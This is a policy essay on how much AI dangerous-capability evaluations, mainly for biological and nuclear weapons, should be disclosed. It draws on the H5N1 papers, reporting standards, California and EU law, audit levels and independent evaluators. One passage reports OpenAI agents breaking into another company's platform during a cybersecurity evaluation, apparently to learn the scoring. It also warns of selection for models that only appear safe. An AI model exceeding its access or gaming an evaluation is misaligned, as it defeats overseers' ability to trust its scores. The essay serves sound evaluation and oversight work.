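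The post gives the example of stockpiling protective equipment. Powered respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost $40 billion at $500 each, and they last about five years. To justify that spending, advocates would have to explain which pathogens make the respirators necessary and why ordinary equipment would not be enough. If they consider those details too dangerous to discuss, nobody else can check the argument. A mentor quoted in the post says that outsiders have become suspicious of policy advice given without its full reasoning.

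Several experts in *Anonymous answers* see problems with secrecy. One recalls that when they entered the field, they struggled even to find out what the problem was, because people would not describe it. Another suspects that the community's threat models contain severe mistakes that nobody can point out. This expert also says that a few people have gained great influence by controlling sensitive information, and that they are wrong too often on matters others can check to justify such trust. Bostrom gives a similar warning about government secrecy, quoting the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's observation that access to secrets is the main source of power for many insiders.

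The same thing could go wrong with a dangerous-capability evaluation. If its designers are wrong about where attackers usually fail, and show the questions only to colleagues who share their view, nobody is likely to correct the mistake. Evaluators may then judge a model safe because it does badly at something attackers don't need.

In defence of caution, a grantmaker who commented on the post argued that information hazards are only one cause of the field's secrecy. Organisations also publish little because writing takes time, or because they worry about donors and public relations, and they could fix those problems without revealing anything dangerous. Another commenter pointed out that natural pandemics and laboratory accidents are enough to justify most biosecurity policies, including stockpiles of basic protective equipment, so advocates rarely need to discuss deliberate attacks. That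 is a good answer for policy advice but not for weapons tests, because their purpose is to assess deliberate misuse.

Other defenders think withholding is worth the damage it does. One expert in *Anonymous answers* finds it irritating not to be able to discuss important issues but still thinks care is necessary, and objects to colleagues who find a frightening paper and then publish an explanation of how to misuse it. Even the forum post argues for more nuance rather than less caution, and suggests clearer written guidance, a hotline for people unsure whether something is hazardous, and a private forum with controlled membership.

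This criticism applies to some parts of a test more than others. People can debate whether attackers fail at planning or at the laboratory bench without themselves seeing any instructions, so hiding the whole threat model greatly limits outside scrutiny and adds little security. Hiding an answer key limits scrutiny less, although the New York exams show that errors in a key can go unnoticed until someone outside reads it.

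### Keeping a test usable

An evaluator may also withhold a harmless test to prevent contamination. VirBench tests how well AI agents find data on viruses. Its makers published their code but not the full set of questions, which researchers can request. *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026) explains that they wanted to keep models from memorising the answers. Contamination can remain a concern even after test writers remove the most dangerous content. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), SecureBio's virology test excludes explicitly hazardous material, but a model that had memorised its questions would still get a misleading score.

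*Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* explains that SecureBio gives the requests in BioTIER, its test of refusals, only to AI developers and verified researchers. Because developers could train their models on these requests, SecureBio also keeps a held-out set to detect leaks. A model trained to refuse these particular requests would look safer than it is, and might still answer similar ones.

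These are precautions, and neither VirBench's makers nor Marshall and colleagues offer them as evidence that contamination has happened. The drop in scores that Bean and colleagues reported on new school mathematics problems is better evidence, but it comes from a different kind of test. Outsiders cannot easily find out how much contamination affects weapons tests, because they would need to see both the questions and the training data.

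Even perfect secrecy would not prevent every distortion. Shevlane and colleagues warn that if developers keep the models that pass safety evaluations and change or discard those that fail, they may gradually favour training methods that produce models which only appear safe. This can happen even if developers see only the scores and never the questions. Evaluators may also have to protect the scoring from the models being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into another company's platform, and the independent evaluator METR concluded that the break-in seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation was scored.

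### Legal limits on publication

The law prevents evaluators from publishing some test material. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts all data on the design of nuclear weapons unless the government has declassified it, and makes no exception for data that private researchers work out themselves. A company therefore could not simply write and publish a detailed test of bomb design. This probably helps explain why a government agency tests Claude's nuclear knowledge and gives Anthropic only high-level results.

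Classification can also cover new ideas in other fields. One expert in *Anonymous answers* explains that people who discover a new vulnerability while working on a US government contract have to check it against a classification guide, and that the discovery may become secret automatically. Academics who make the same discovery on their own have no such guide. The expert would like them to have one, along with a safe way to tell the people who could fix the problem. A biologist writing test questions for an AI company may also lack both.

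Export controls reach further into civilian research. They restrict sending certain goods and technical information abroad, and publishing information can count as sending it abroad because foreigners can read it. Li and colleagues removed sensitive material from their public test partly to comply with American export rules. The European Union requires a permit to export some "dual-use" information. After a virologist tried to publish a study of bird flu, a legal dispute arose in the Netherlands over how far that rule applies to scientific papers.

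### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for human flu. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the University of Tokyo, separately did the same. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the work to find out how the virus might start to spread between people. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

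In October 2011 the manuscripts went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, a reprint of a 2012 *Nature* article, reports that the board's members debated them for five and a half weeks, in hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls. On 21 November they recommended redaction for the first time since the board began in 2005. The journals would publish the conclusions, but only approved scientists and health officials would receive the methods and data.

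NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that the experiments showed H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. This had been uncertain and mattered for preparing for a pandemic, but the details could have let someone else make such a virus. In Bostrom's terms, the board was therefore willing to release the idea but not the data. One member, the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall, at first disliked redaction as a "slippery slope", but decided that the experiments were too easy to repeat. Another, the public-health researcher Michael Osterholm, stressed that nobody could take the papers back once they were out.

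The government accepted the board's advice in December. Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, understood the board's motives but considered the full details of flu research essential for public health, according to *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*, a report by CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota news service.

Redaction required a way to send the missing pages to people who needed them, and nobody had created one. NIH director Francis Collins told the board that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set one up quickly. Secrecy also threatened a 2011 agreement under which countries share flu samples and information. Officials in countries such as Indonesia, where the virus had ruined poultry farmers, saw redaction as withholding information from them. The board's acting chair, Paul Keim, said the plan had been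 "universally panned".

In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a closed meeting, mostly of academic flu researchers, which recommended publishing both papers in full. Fouchier and Kawaoka explained there that their viruses did not necessarily kill the ferrets, which some people had not realised. They then revised their manuscripts, and the NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March. Redaction was no longer practical by then, so the board had to choose between full publication and none. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

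The majority thought the mutations described in Fouchier's paper did not produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the paper would not allow misuse in the near term. They also expected it to help health officials monitor flu viruses, and they feared that withholding it would damage international cooperation. The minority thought the altered virus seemed as dangerous as the original and that the paper would immediately and directly help anyone who wanted to make it. They doubted that the information would be of much use for monitoring soon.

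Even the majority wanted some information withheld. The board said the paper should leave out any additional information that would enable someone to build a virus with both properties. Both sides also agreed on the "critical need" for a way to share sensitive findings with people who had a legitimate reason to see them.

Fouchier still needed permission from his own government. According to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*, he faced up to six years in prison and $102,000 in fines for publishing without an export licence, although it was unclear whether the law covered his manuscript. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 21 June (Avian Flu Diary, 2012).

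The Erasmus Medical Center challenged the export licence requirement in court and lost in 2013. An appeals court annulled that ruling in mid-2015. According to slides from UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office, the court reasoned that the medical centre had no case because it had already received its licence. The annulment left undecided whether publishing such a paper is an export. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) reports that the Dutch government nevertheless considered its approach vindicated.

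Supporters of openness can point out that redaction failed as soon as officials tried to carry it out, and that it strained relations with countries whose help was essential. Some people also misunderstood how lethal the viruses were when the first recommendation was made, and discussion with the authors and other experts corrected the mistake. A small group judging secret material may similarly misunderstand a weapons test.

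Supporters of withholding can reply that full publication won partly because controlled access was not ready. Keim and several other board members said they would still have preferred controlled access. Osterholm complained that the presentations at the March meeting were one-sided, which the board's director at the NIH denied. There was also a possible conflict of interest, since the NIH managed the board, had funded the research and funded many of the members. One of them, the virologist Michael Imperiale, admitted that this had crossed his mind but said he followed his conscience in supporting publication.

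Controlled access should be easier to arrange for dangerous-capability evaluations than for the bird flu papers. Health officials and flu laboratories in many countries had reasons to read those papers, whereas a weapons test has fewer legitimate readers, mainly developers, government institutes and independent evaluators. Its answer key also has less public value than a warning about a natural virus. The industry has started to decide who may see what. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) puts private datasets in the most restricted of its three levels. But an evaluator that promises to show a test to trusted reviewers still has to decide who qualifies and whether it can legally send them the material. The NSABB recommended redaction before anyone had settled those questions, and four months later it had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

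## Partial publication through disclosure tiers, reporting standards and redaction rules

The NSABB had to improvise its redactions after the scientists had submitted their papers. Since 2025, an industry body, a group of researchers and several governments have written rules that AI evaluators can apply before they draft a report. All the rules allow a developer to describe a weapons test without printing its questions. They differ mainly on whether a developer must explain what it left out, and on how to treat details whose danger is unclear, such as how the testers drew out the model's abilities.

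### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published in March 2025, sorts 18 kinds of information about biological evaluations by who may read them. The Forum describes the tiers as its member firms' preliminary thinking, drawn from discussions with experts. These firms develop AI, so companies that run the tests helped decide what outsiders should see.

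| Tier | Readers | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question; scientific field; outline of the methods; methods and results for public benchmarks; background of human participants; models tested*; example tasks*; method of analysis*; main findings*; limitations |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key suppliers and intermediaries | Complete threat models*; in-depth methods; detailed analysis and interpretation*; elicitation techniques* |
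| Private | The developer and, where appropriate, evaluators or government agencies | Specific weaknesses of a model*; training data; private datasets |

*The tier may change with the result of the evaluation.

The Forum would widen the audience for a piece of information only when there is high confidence that doing so creates no information or attention hazard. For a benchmark, the developer would still publish the model's accuracy, any human scores, and one example question with hazardous details, such as the name of a virus, removed. For the 33 Deloitte questions, this would have supplied the example that Reed and colleagues found missing.

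Withholding the second tier would hinder a critic most, because it contains the in-depth methods, including those of uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with AI help than without it. The Forum wants those methods shared only within trusted networks or kept private. But uplift studies can matter more than question sets, as they did for Claude Opus 4, when Anthropic tested how well participants could plan to acquire a weapon.

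The second tier also includes detailed interpretation. The public would therefore see a score and a risk level, but only trusted readers would see much of the reasoning that connects them, which is where doubts about construct validity arise.

The second tier covers methods and datasets that are too sensitive to release, but also some that are merely proprietary, such as a benchmark a company built for its own use. Readers therefore cannot tell from the tier alone whether a detail is secret for safety or commercial reasons.

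Many experts wanted developers to publish their elicitation techniques, but the Forum did not find enough agreement to put these in the public tier. It suggests that developers could instead publish the hours they spent on elicitation or their general approach, such as giving the model tools. Rough figures like these can be enough to support a serious objection, as the outside assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 showed.

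### When disclosure depends on the result

Eight of the 18 kinds of information carry an asterisk. For example, a developer would normally publish its main findings, but not if they confirmed a specific new biological threat. It could disclose a model's weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

The Frontier Model Forum reports that some experts want more openness in every category when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. They argue that outsiders need the details to review the claim, and that such a result has less potential for harm because the evaluator has already checked that the ability is absent. But if the model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may choose to publish little beyond the overall level of risk.

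This argument works well for the model's answers, since poor advice about making a weapon is of little use to an attacker, but not for the answer key, which contains the same instructions whatever the model scored. The argument also depends on the claim being true. An outsider checking the claim would first want to see the elicitation, most of which the Forum's general rule keeps from the public.

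When disclosure depends on the result, readers can also learn something from missing details. Suppose that 20 of every 100 models cross a developer's danger threshold, and the developer withholds the details for 18 of them. It also withholds the details for 24 of the 80 models that don't cross it, because of trade secrets or lack of time. A reader who finds no details can then infer a 43% chance that the model crossed the threshold (18 of 42), compared with 20% for all models.

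Now suppose the developer withholds details for only four of the harmless models. A model with withheld details then has an 82% chance of being dangerous (18 of 22). The more a developer publishes about harmless models, the more strongly withholding details suggests danger. An attacker can make the same inference, so withholding a result could create an attention hazard.

When a developer publishes the overall risk level, readers no longer have to guess it from the missing details. They may still wonder why a report gives nine test results and omits a tenth. The tenth test could have revealed a dangerous ability, or it could have been so poor that the developer was embarrassed to describe it. A developer that chooses the disclosure tier after seeing the result can withhold a poor test and imply that it revealed a dangerous ability.

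One remedy is to assign each kind of information to a disclosure tier before testing and keep it there whatever the score. Withholding details would then reveal nothing about the result, but the developer would have to withhold some harmless details. A milder remedy is to give an independent body, before the test, a list of the results that would lead the developer to withhold details. That body could later confirm that the developer had followed the list.

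### STREAM's 28 criteria

STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues released in August 2025, starts from what a reader needs to judge a test, whereas the Forum starts from what different readers are allowed to see. STREAM's first version has 28 criteria in six groups. Three criteria cover the threat the test relates to, nine cover how the evaluators built and scored the test, three cover elicitation, three cover the model's performance, and five cover the human or other scores used for comparison. The last five cover interpretation, including what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion and how long staff had to consider the results before release.

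Some criteria apply only to human graders and others only to automated graders. A test that only people grade, and that has human scores for comparison, has to meet 23 of the 28 criteria.

On each criterion, a report scores 0 if it misses any part of the minimum requirement, 0.5 if it meets the whole minimum, and 1 if it also meets all or most of a further requirement. Assessors score each test separately, except on matters such as the overall conclusion, which a report needs to explain only once. They count only what the model report itself contains, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the benchmark's own paper.

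McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent empty compliance by replacing vague questions with specific ones. For example, they ask whether a report gives the question writers' experience and states if anyone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than whether it describes how the test was developed.

The criterion on answer keys shows how the scoring works. To meet the minimum, a report must name the organisation behind the test and, if the developer's own staff wrote the key, give their qualifications. For full credit, it must also state whether anyone checked the key, describe any checks, and explain what happened to any ambiguous questions. The table applies the criterion to Halden AI, an invented developer with an invented 40-question test of laboratory knowledge.

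| What Halden AI's report contains | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Domain experts" prepared the answer key. | 0 | Neither their employer nor their qualifications appear. |
| Four Halden employees with doctorates in microbiology wrote the key. | 0.5 | This meets the minimum, but the report is silent about checking. |
| The same four wrote the key. Two outside virologists then answered every question without seeing it, and Halden corrected two answers and dropped three ambiguous questions. | 1 | The report describes the authors, the check and its outcome. |
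| The same four wrote the key. Halden calls the checks sensitive, but says it gave the full record to a government institute, which states in the report that it has read the record and found the checks adequate. | 1 | The institute's statement replaces the missing details. |
| The same four wrote the key, and nobody checked it. | 1 | The report states plainly that there was no check. |

STREAM gives full marks for an unchecked key because of its purpose. McCaslin and colleagues say that it rates reporting, and that a report can comply even if the tests in it are "highly flawed". They warn against using it directly to judge whether a model is safe. The standard is meant to help readers spot good reasons to distrust a test score, such as the fact that nobody checked Halden's key. A table of STREAM totals leaves out that fact, so someone who sees only the table might conclude that Halden's test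 was excellent.

The fourth row relies on third-party attestation. A developer loses no credit for omitting sensitive information if its report confirms that it gave that specific information to an independent body, and that body provides a relevant attestation. A general statement that the developer consulted a government institute would not be enough. However, STREAM does not specify how much the body must vouch for. The body could attest only that it has seen the record, but this would not support the validity of the test unless it also attested that the checks were sound.

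The exemption also covers some commercially sensitive details, because McCaslin and colleagues did not want to make developers reveal proprietary methods. A developer can therefore get full marks for a report while withholding details that are not dangerous.

Relatively little of the information STREAM covers looks hazardous to publish. On a rough reading, six of the 28 criteria could require disclosing something an attacker might use: the threat model, the example question, the instructions for human graders, the instructions for automated graders, the methods of getting around safeguards, and the other elicitation techniques. A developer that considers scores dangerous would add a few more criteria to this list. Most of the rest concern people, procedures, numbers and dates. An attacker seems unlikely to benefit from learning that three people marked each answer or that the safety team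 had two weeks to study the results.

STREAM also requires a statement of who might attack, by what kind of route and with what help from AI. "A novice trying to make a known virus with advice on laboratory work" would cover the basics. This is less detailed than the complete threat models that the Forum reserves for trusted readers, so a developer could follow both.

STREAM and the Forum conflict over interpretation and elicitation. For full credit, STREAM requires a public explanation of how particular tests led to the conclusion about risk, and a highly detailed account of elicitation, including the time and computing limits. The Forum would send much of this to trusted readers only. A developer could satisfy both by combining a short public account with an attestation, but the public would have to rely on the attesting body for two of the details most relevant to validity.

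The first version of STREAM covers only benchmarks, but McCaslin and colleagues add preliminary advice on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. They note, for example, that participants recruited from an AI company's staff may be more technically skilled than many attackers, and that people in the group without AI may use a chatbot after hours or see AI-written answers in search results. Laboratory studies also often replace a dangerous pathogen with a harmless one, which may be easier or harder to make.

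Researchers are advised to report how they recruited participants, whether they trained them to use AI, which safeguards were active and how they detected cheating. A developer could disclose all of this without naming a pathogen. The Forum would publish the participants' background but keep much of the rest private, which seems hard to justify on safety grounds.

### Example questions and Canada's default of openness

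Both the Forum and STREAM call for developers to publish one redacted example of a benchmark question. In the made-up example from McCaslin and colleagues, the redacted answer still shows that the hidden procedure is about 600 words long, and a note places the question in the 54th percentile for difficulty. Readers can tell how demanding the test is, but not whether the hidden procedure is correct.

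Canada's AI Safety Institute suggests in its 2026 guide, which ISED published, that evaluators explain how they created and validated any dataset that is too dangerous to release. They should also provide enough metadata (information about the questions, such as their number and format) for outsiders to interpret the results, and possibly synthetic examples. Only carefully vetted people who need the full contents for a legitimate purpose would receive them.

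A synthetic question is one that the evaluator invents for publication, perhaps about a harmless organism. Readers can follow the whole question, answer and rubric, but nobody outside knows how closely it resembles the real questions. A redacted question comes from the real test, but an attacker with specialist knowledge may be able to fill in what is missing. STREAM's requirement to say whether an example is representative would help with both kinds, although readers would still have to trust the evaluator's statement.

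The more important difference is in the default. The Canadian guide says that "the default posture should be to maximize transparency", whereas the Forum wants confidence that disclosure is safe before information reaches more people. Both defaults would keep an answer key with real instructions secret. If nobody has shown a detail to be either dangerous or harmless, the Canadian default favours publishing it and the Forum's favours withholding it. There is little direct evidence of how much leaked test material helps attackers, so the default will settle many cases.

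Under the Canadian guide, evaluators should also make clear the formula or code behind a score, the instructions for human graders and, if a model did the grading, its version and prompt. They should disclose any relationship with the developer. They may withhold details that they judge would help someone misuse a model. The guide does not specify how much metadata is enough, so two evaluators could follow it and publish very different amounts.

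Governments have not yet agreed on how much evaluators should disclose. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together nine countries and the European Union. Its members agree that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a February 2026 post by the UK's AI Security Institute. But they left open what evaluators should share and what they should withhold, and did not agree on how flexible a reporting template should be.

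The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. It covers existing tests with automatic grading. It excludes uplift studies, attempts to break safeguards, the writing of new tests and the interpretation of results, which account for much of the difficulty with weapons evaluations. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents the Canadian guide separately, as one member's contribution to the open question about sharing.

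The joint guidance advises evaluators to inspect test questions by hand where possible before relying on a benchmark, but it also notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces contamination. Secrecy can therefore hinder even professionals, because an independent evaluator can inspect the questions in another organisation's secret test only if the owner gives it access.

### What the law requires of a developer that redacts

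California and the European Union have both written rules on what developers may remove from safety documents. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Its main reporting duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations.

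The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, requires these companies to publish a report with each new frontier model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If it does, it must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version and keep the unredacted information for five years.

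The duty to justify redactions addresses the complaint that developers call details "sensitive" without saying why. A company would have to indicate, for instance, whether it removed a passage to protect the public or a trade secret. However, the law requires an explanation only as far as the reason for the redaction permits. That is sensible when the explanation would itself reveal a hazard, but it also lets a reluctant company be vague.

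A larger gap is that the law requires companies to publish summaries of risk assessments, and a summary can leave out the number of questions, the graders and the elicitation methods without any redaction. The duty to explain redactions probably does not apply to details that were never in the document. A developer that publishes a short, uninformative summary may therefore have less to justify than one that publishes a long report with a few passages redacted.

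The law also gives state officials no routine right to read the information that developers must keep, although a court could presumably order a company to produce it. An earlier bill, SB 1047 (the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*), would have required developers to give the state's Attorney General access to their unredacted safety protocols. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened the expert group whose work preceded SB 53, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

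Martinez points out in a law review post that SB 53 lets developers redact only published documents. The permission does not cover the confidential summaries they must also send the state about catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Martinez worries that this limit could conflict with developers' confidentiality agreements with outside firms, including firms that help evaluate models.

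Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the revenue threshold. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. That rule may matter more than the redaction rule when a developer publishes a reassuring score knowing that the test was poor.

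The European Union requires developers to explain less to the public but disclose far more to the regulator. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how developers of general-purpose AI can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Code is voluntary, and companies may show compliance in other ways. Its safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting explain in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, that they assumed it would apply to about five to 15 companies.

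A company that signs the chapter promises to give the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, a report by the time it releases a model. In some cases the full report can follow up to 15 business days later. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires it. For a US developer, that exception could cover classified material about nuclear weapons, but it would not cover trade secrets. The AI Act's confidentiality rules protect whatever the company sends.

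The report must describe the tests, the scoring and the elicitation, and compare the model's results with human scores where that makes sense. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. For a secret test about weapons, the samples would be real test questions and the model's answers. The Forum's private tier would normally cover such a dataset, but that tier allows disclosure to government agencies.

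Random selection prevents a developer from choosing its best question as the example, but five samples are few. If 30% of the questions in a large test had an obvious flaw, five random ones would include at least one flawed question about 83% of the time. If only 5% did, the chance would be about 23%. The sample should expose a test that covers the wrong kind of knowledge throughout, but could easily miss a few errors in the answer key. To find those errors, the reader would also have to work out the answers, because the Code's requirement covers the model's inputs and outputs and does not mention the key.

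Under the Code, evaluations should be reproducible. A company can show this by, for example, securely releasing adequate amounts of test data, code and elicitation techniques to the AI Office. Companies must also keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after releasing a model, twice as long as California requires for redacted information.

The public gets much less. Signatories publish a summary of the report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and the summary needs to describe the results and safeguards only at a high level. They may remove material that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Unlike California's law, the measure on public summaries does not require them to explain what they removed.

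According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, including by demanding information or access to a model. The effect of these powers will depend partly on staffing. When the Code came out, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. The unit needs specialists who can tell a good virology question from a bad one. It would also have to publish its judgement for outsiders to benefit, because a confidential report gives the public no more evidence about the test than the company's own summary does.

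## Confidential review by independent evaluators and government institutes

Advocates of confidential review want a few vetted people to examine everything, including the secret questions, and then tell the public what they concluded. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Frontier AI Auditing*, arguing that openness alone cannot justify trust in the most capable AI systems because many safety details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. They also don't trust companies to check their own work. They compare confidential review to financial auditing, in which auditors read a company's private accounts and publish an opinion for investors who never see those accounts.

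Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research. The proposal would bring these organisations more work, but their staff also know from experience how much developers let outsiders see.

### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors may report finding no problem even though one spent three weeks testing a model and the other spent three years inside the company. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance so that readers can tell such reports apart. The last column of the table applies these levels to weapons tests.

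| Level | Time and rough cost | What auditors see | What they could establish about a secret weapons test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of the model, its written reasoning, a little internal information | How the model does on the auditors' own test |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Also full safety arguments, samples of test logs, staff interviews, the model without safeguards | Whether the company ran its tests as described and reported them fairly |
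| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data, and internal messages about safety | Whether the company left out tests or models |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | The same, even if the company tries hard to deceive |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought the third and fourth might become feasible during 2027 if large investments began soon.

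A careful audit can still mislead if it examines the wrong version of a model. A developer keeps many versions, including internal ones with fewer safeguards, and often changes the filters and tools around the version it sells. An auditor may correctly report that one version scored low on a weapons test while a more dangerous version goes unexamined. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, treating one part of a company as the whole. From the second level upwards, auditors would check that the model they tested is the one customers use.

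Even a high level of assurance doesn't make a test valid. Auditors who rerun a company's test and get the same score show only that the company reported its score honestly. Brundage and colleagues therefore give auditors a separate duty to check construct validity, elicitation and how closely the test resembles real use. They want auditors to choose their own measures and success criteria rather than accept the company's. They also suggest registering these before the results are known, which would stop a developer from moving a secret threshold after seeing the score.

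### SecureBio's rules for its own tests

The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members test AI systems, has written a standard, AEF-1, for such work. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer. Their payment must not depend on what they find, and they must be free to choose their methods.

SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has published its rules for applying the standard, along with some stricter rules of its own. Its Virology Capabilities Test is closed to the public, though major developers can obtain it through the Frontier Model Forum. Under SecureBio's general rules, when it runs a private test for a developer, it doesn't hand over the solutions or other scoring information. It also keeps a held-out set for each test and regularly compares models' scores on that set with their scores on the rest of the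 test.

SecureBio reports only summary scores, so that developers cannot work out which questions a model got wrong and train it on those. It forbids firms from training on any part of its tests. It also adds canary strings, distinctive text that makes a leaked copy easier to detect, and searches for questions that have become public.

These precautions against contamination make mistakes in the answer key harder to find. A developer whose model scores dangerously high has a strong motive to look for such mistakes. But if it sees neither the key nor the result for each question, it can't compare its model's answers with the official ones, as test-takers in New York could with their own. Only SecureBio and anyone it chooses to ask can then check the key.

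Developers see SecureBio's reports before publication and may identify confidential business information for removal, but they have no authority to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. SecureBio also removes hazardous material, which it identifies by consulting BioTIER, its own set of requests that models should refuse, or people from universities, civil society and government. If it redacts anything, it tells readers whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. Readers learn more from this than from the word "sensitive" alone, but the public cannot read the requests in BioTIER and so cannot check how SecureBio applied it.

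SecureBio has published a report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, separate from the company's own. Under SecureBio's rules, such a report should state which tests it ran, with which tools and settings, on which version of the model, for how long, and whether the developer paid. A reader can compare these details with the developer's model report and notice, for instance, if the developer quotes only the more reassuring of two scores. SecureBio also asks for a version of the model without safety training, and discloses when its access was inadequate.

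Readers still cannot check whether the questions are good or the answers correct. SecureBio holds the answer key, runs the test and vouches for the result. The public therefore has to trust SecureBio that the test is valid, much as it would have to trust a developer, though SecureBio has less reason to want a low score.

### Tests run by governments

Government institutes can employ people with security clearances, and they do not depend on fees from developers. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. In a few cases, developers have let government testers see internal documents and a model's written reasoning, but most outside evaluators have only the access an ordinary user has.

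Some of this work is disclosed more fully than the rest. In late 2024 the two institutes published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, with preliminary results in biology, cyberattacks and software development. The results of the US government's nuclear-risk tests of Claude are not public. Brundage and colleagues also found that model reports sometimes mention outside evaluators without naming them or describing their methods. If a report says only that a government institute tested a model, readers have evidence that the testing took place but can't tell whether the institute thought the developer's own tests were good.

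Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, including a body that inspects the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. They would not leave auditing mainly to governments, which struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to keep up with the industry. They also worry about giving one institution too much power over AI. Governments themselves expect to need outside help. NAAIMES (2026), the international network behind the joint guidance on automated tests, describes third-party evaluators as crucial to trust in advanced AI.

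In July 2026, the US standards agency NIST set out plans for another arrangement, the AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE), in which it holds other organisations' secret tests (NIST, 2026). An organisation gives NIST an unpublished dataset and a task, and developers submit their models. NIST runs the models on the data, which their developers have never seen, then publishes each model's score and its uncertainty, identifying the model, dataset and task. The data's owner learns how leading models perform on its task, and developers can compare their models on equal terms without the data entering anyone's training set.

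AITE started with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes eventually to host hundreds. AITE is not yet suitable for weapons questions. NIST lists security for sensitive but unclassified government information as a feature of the finished programme, so the first three tests presumably contain nothing hazardous.

A neutral host prevents contamination and removes the developer's control over scoring, but it does less to ensure that the test is valid. In the early phases, NIST will choose datasets by how easy they are to add and how much impact it expects. If a dataset's owner has written poor questions, NIST could run them impartially and still publish a precise but misleading score.

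### Running a secret test and reviewing one

An evaluator runs a secret test and reports a score, and a reviewer checks whether that score can support the developer's conclusion. The evaluator needs access to the model, while the reviewer needs the questions, the answer key, the rubric and preferably the raw answers.

Outside evaluators often have time to do little more than collect scores. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed how well the model could do AI research. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, which was too little time for anyone to check properly whether the benchmarks were valid. It described its assessment as preliminary.

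METR (2026) came much closer to a validity review in May, when it examined Anthropic's argument about the risks of AI systems automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of its model. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the level of detail and framing of its questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers from such surveys. METR concluded that the results were weak evidence about the overall risk, and that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion.

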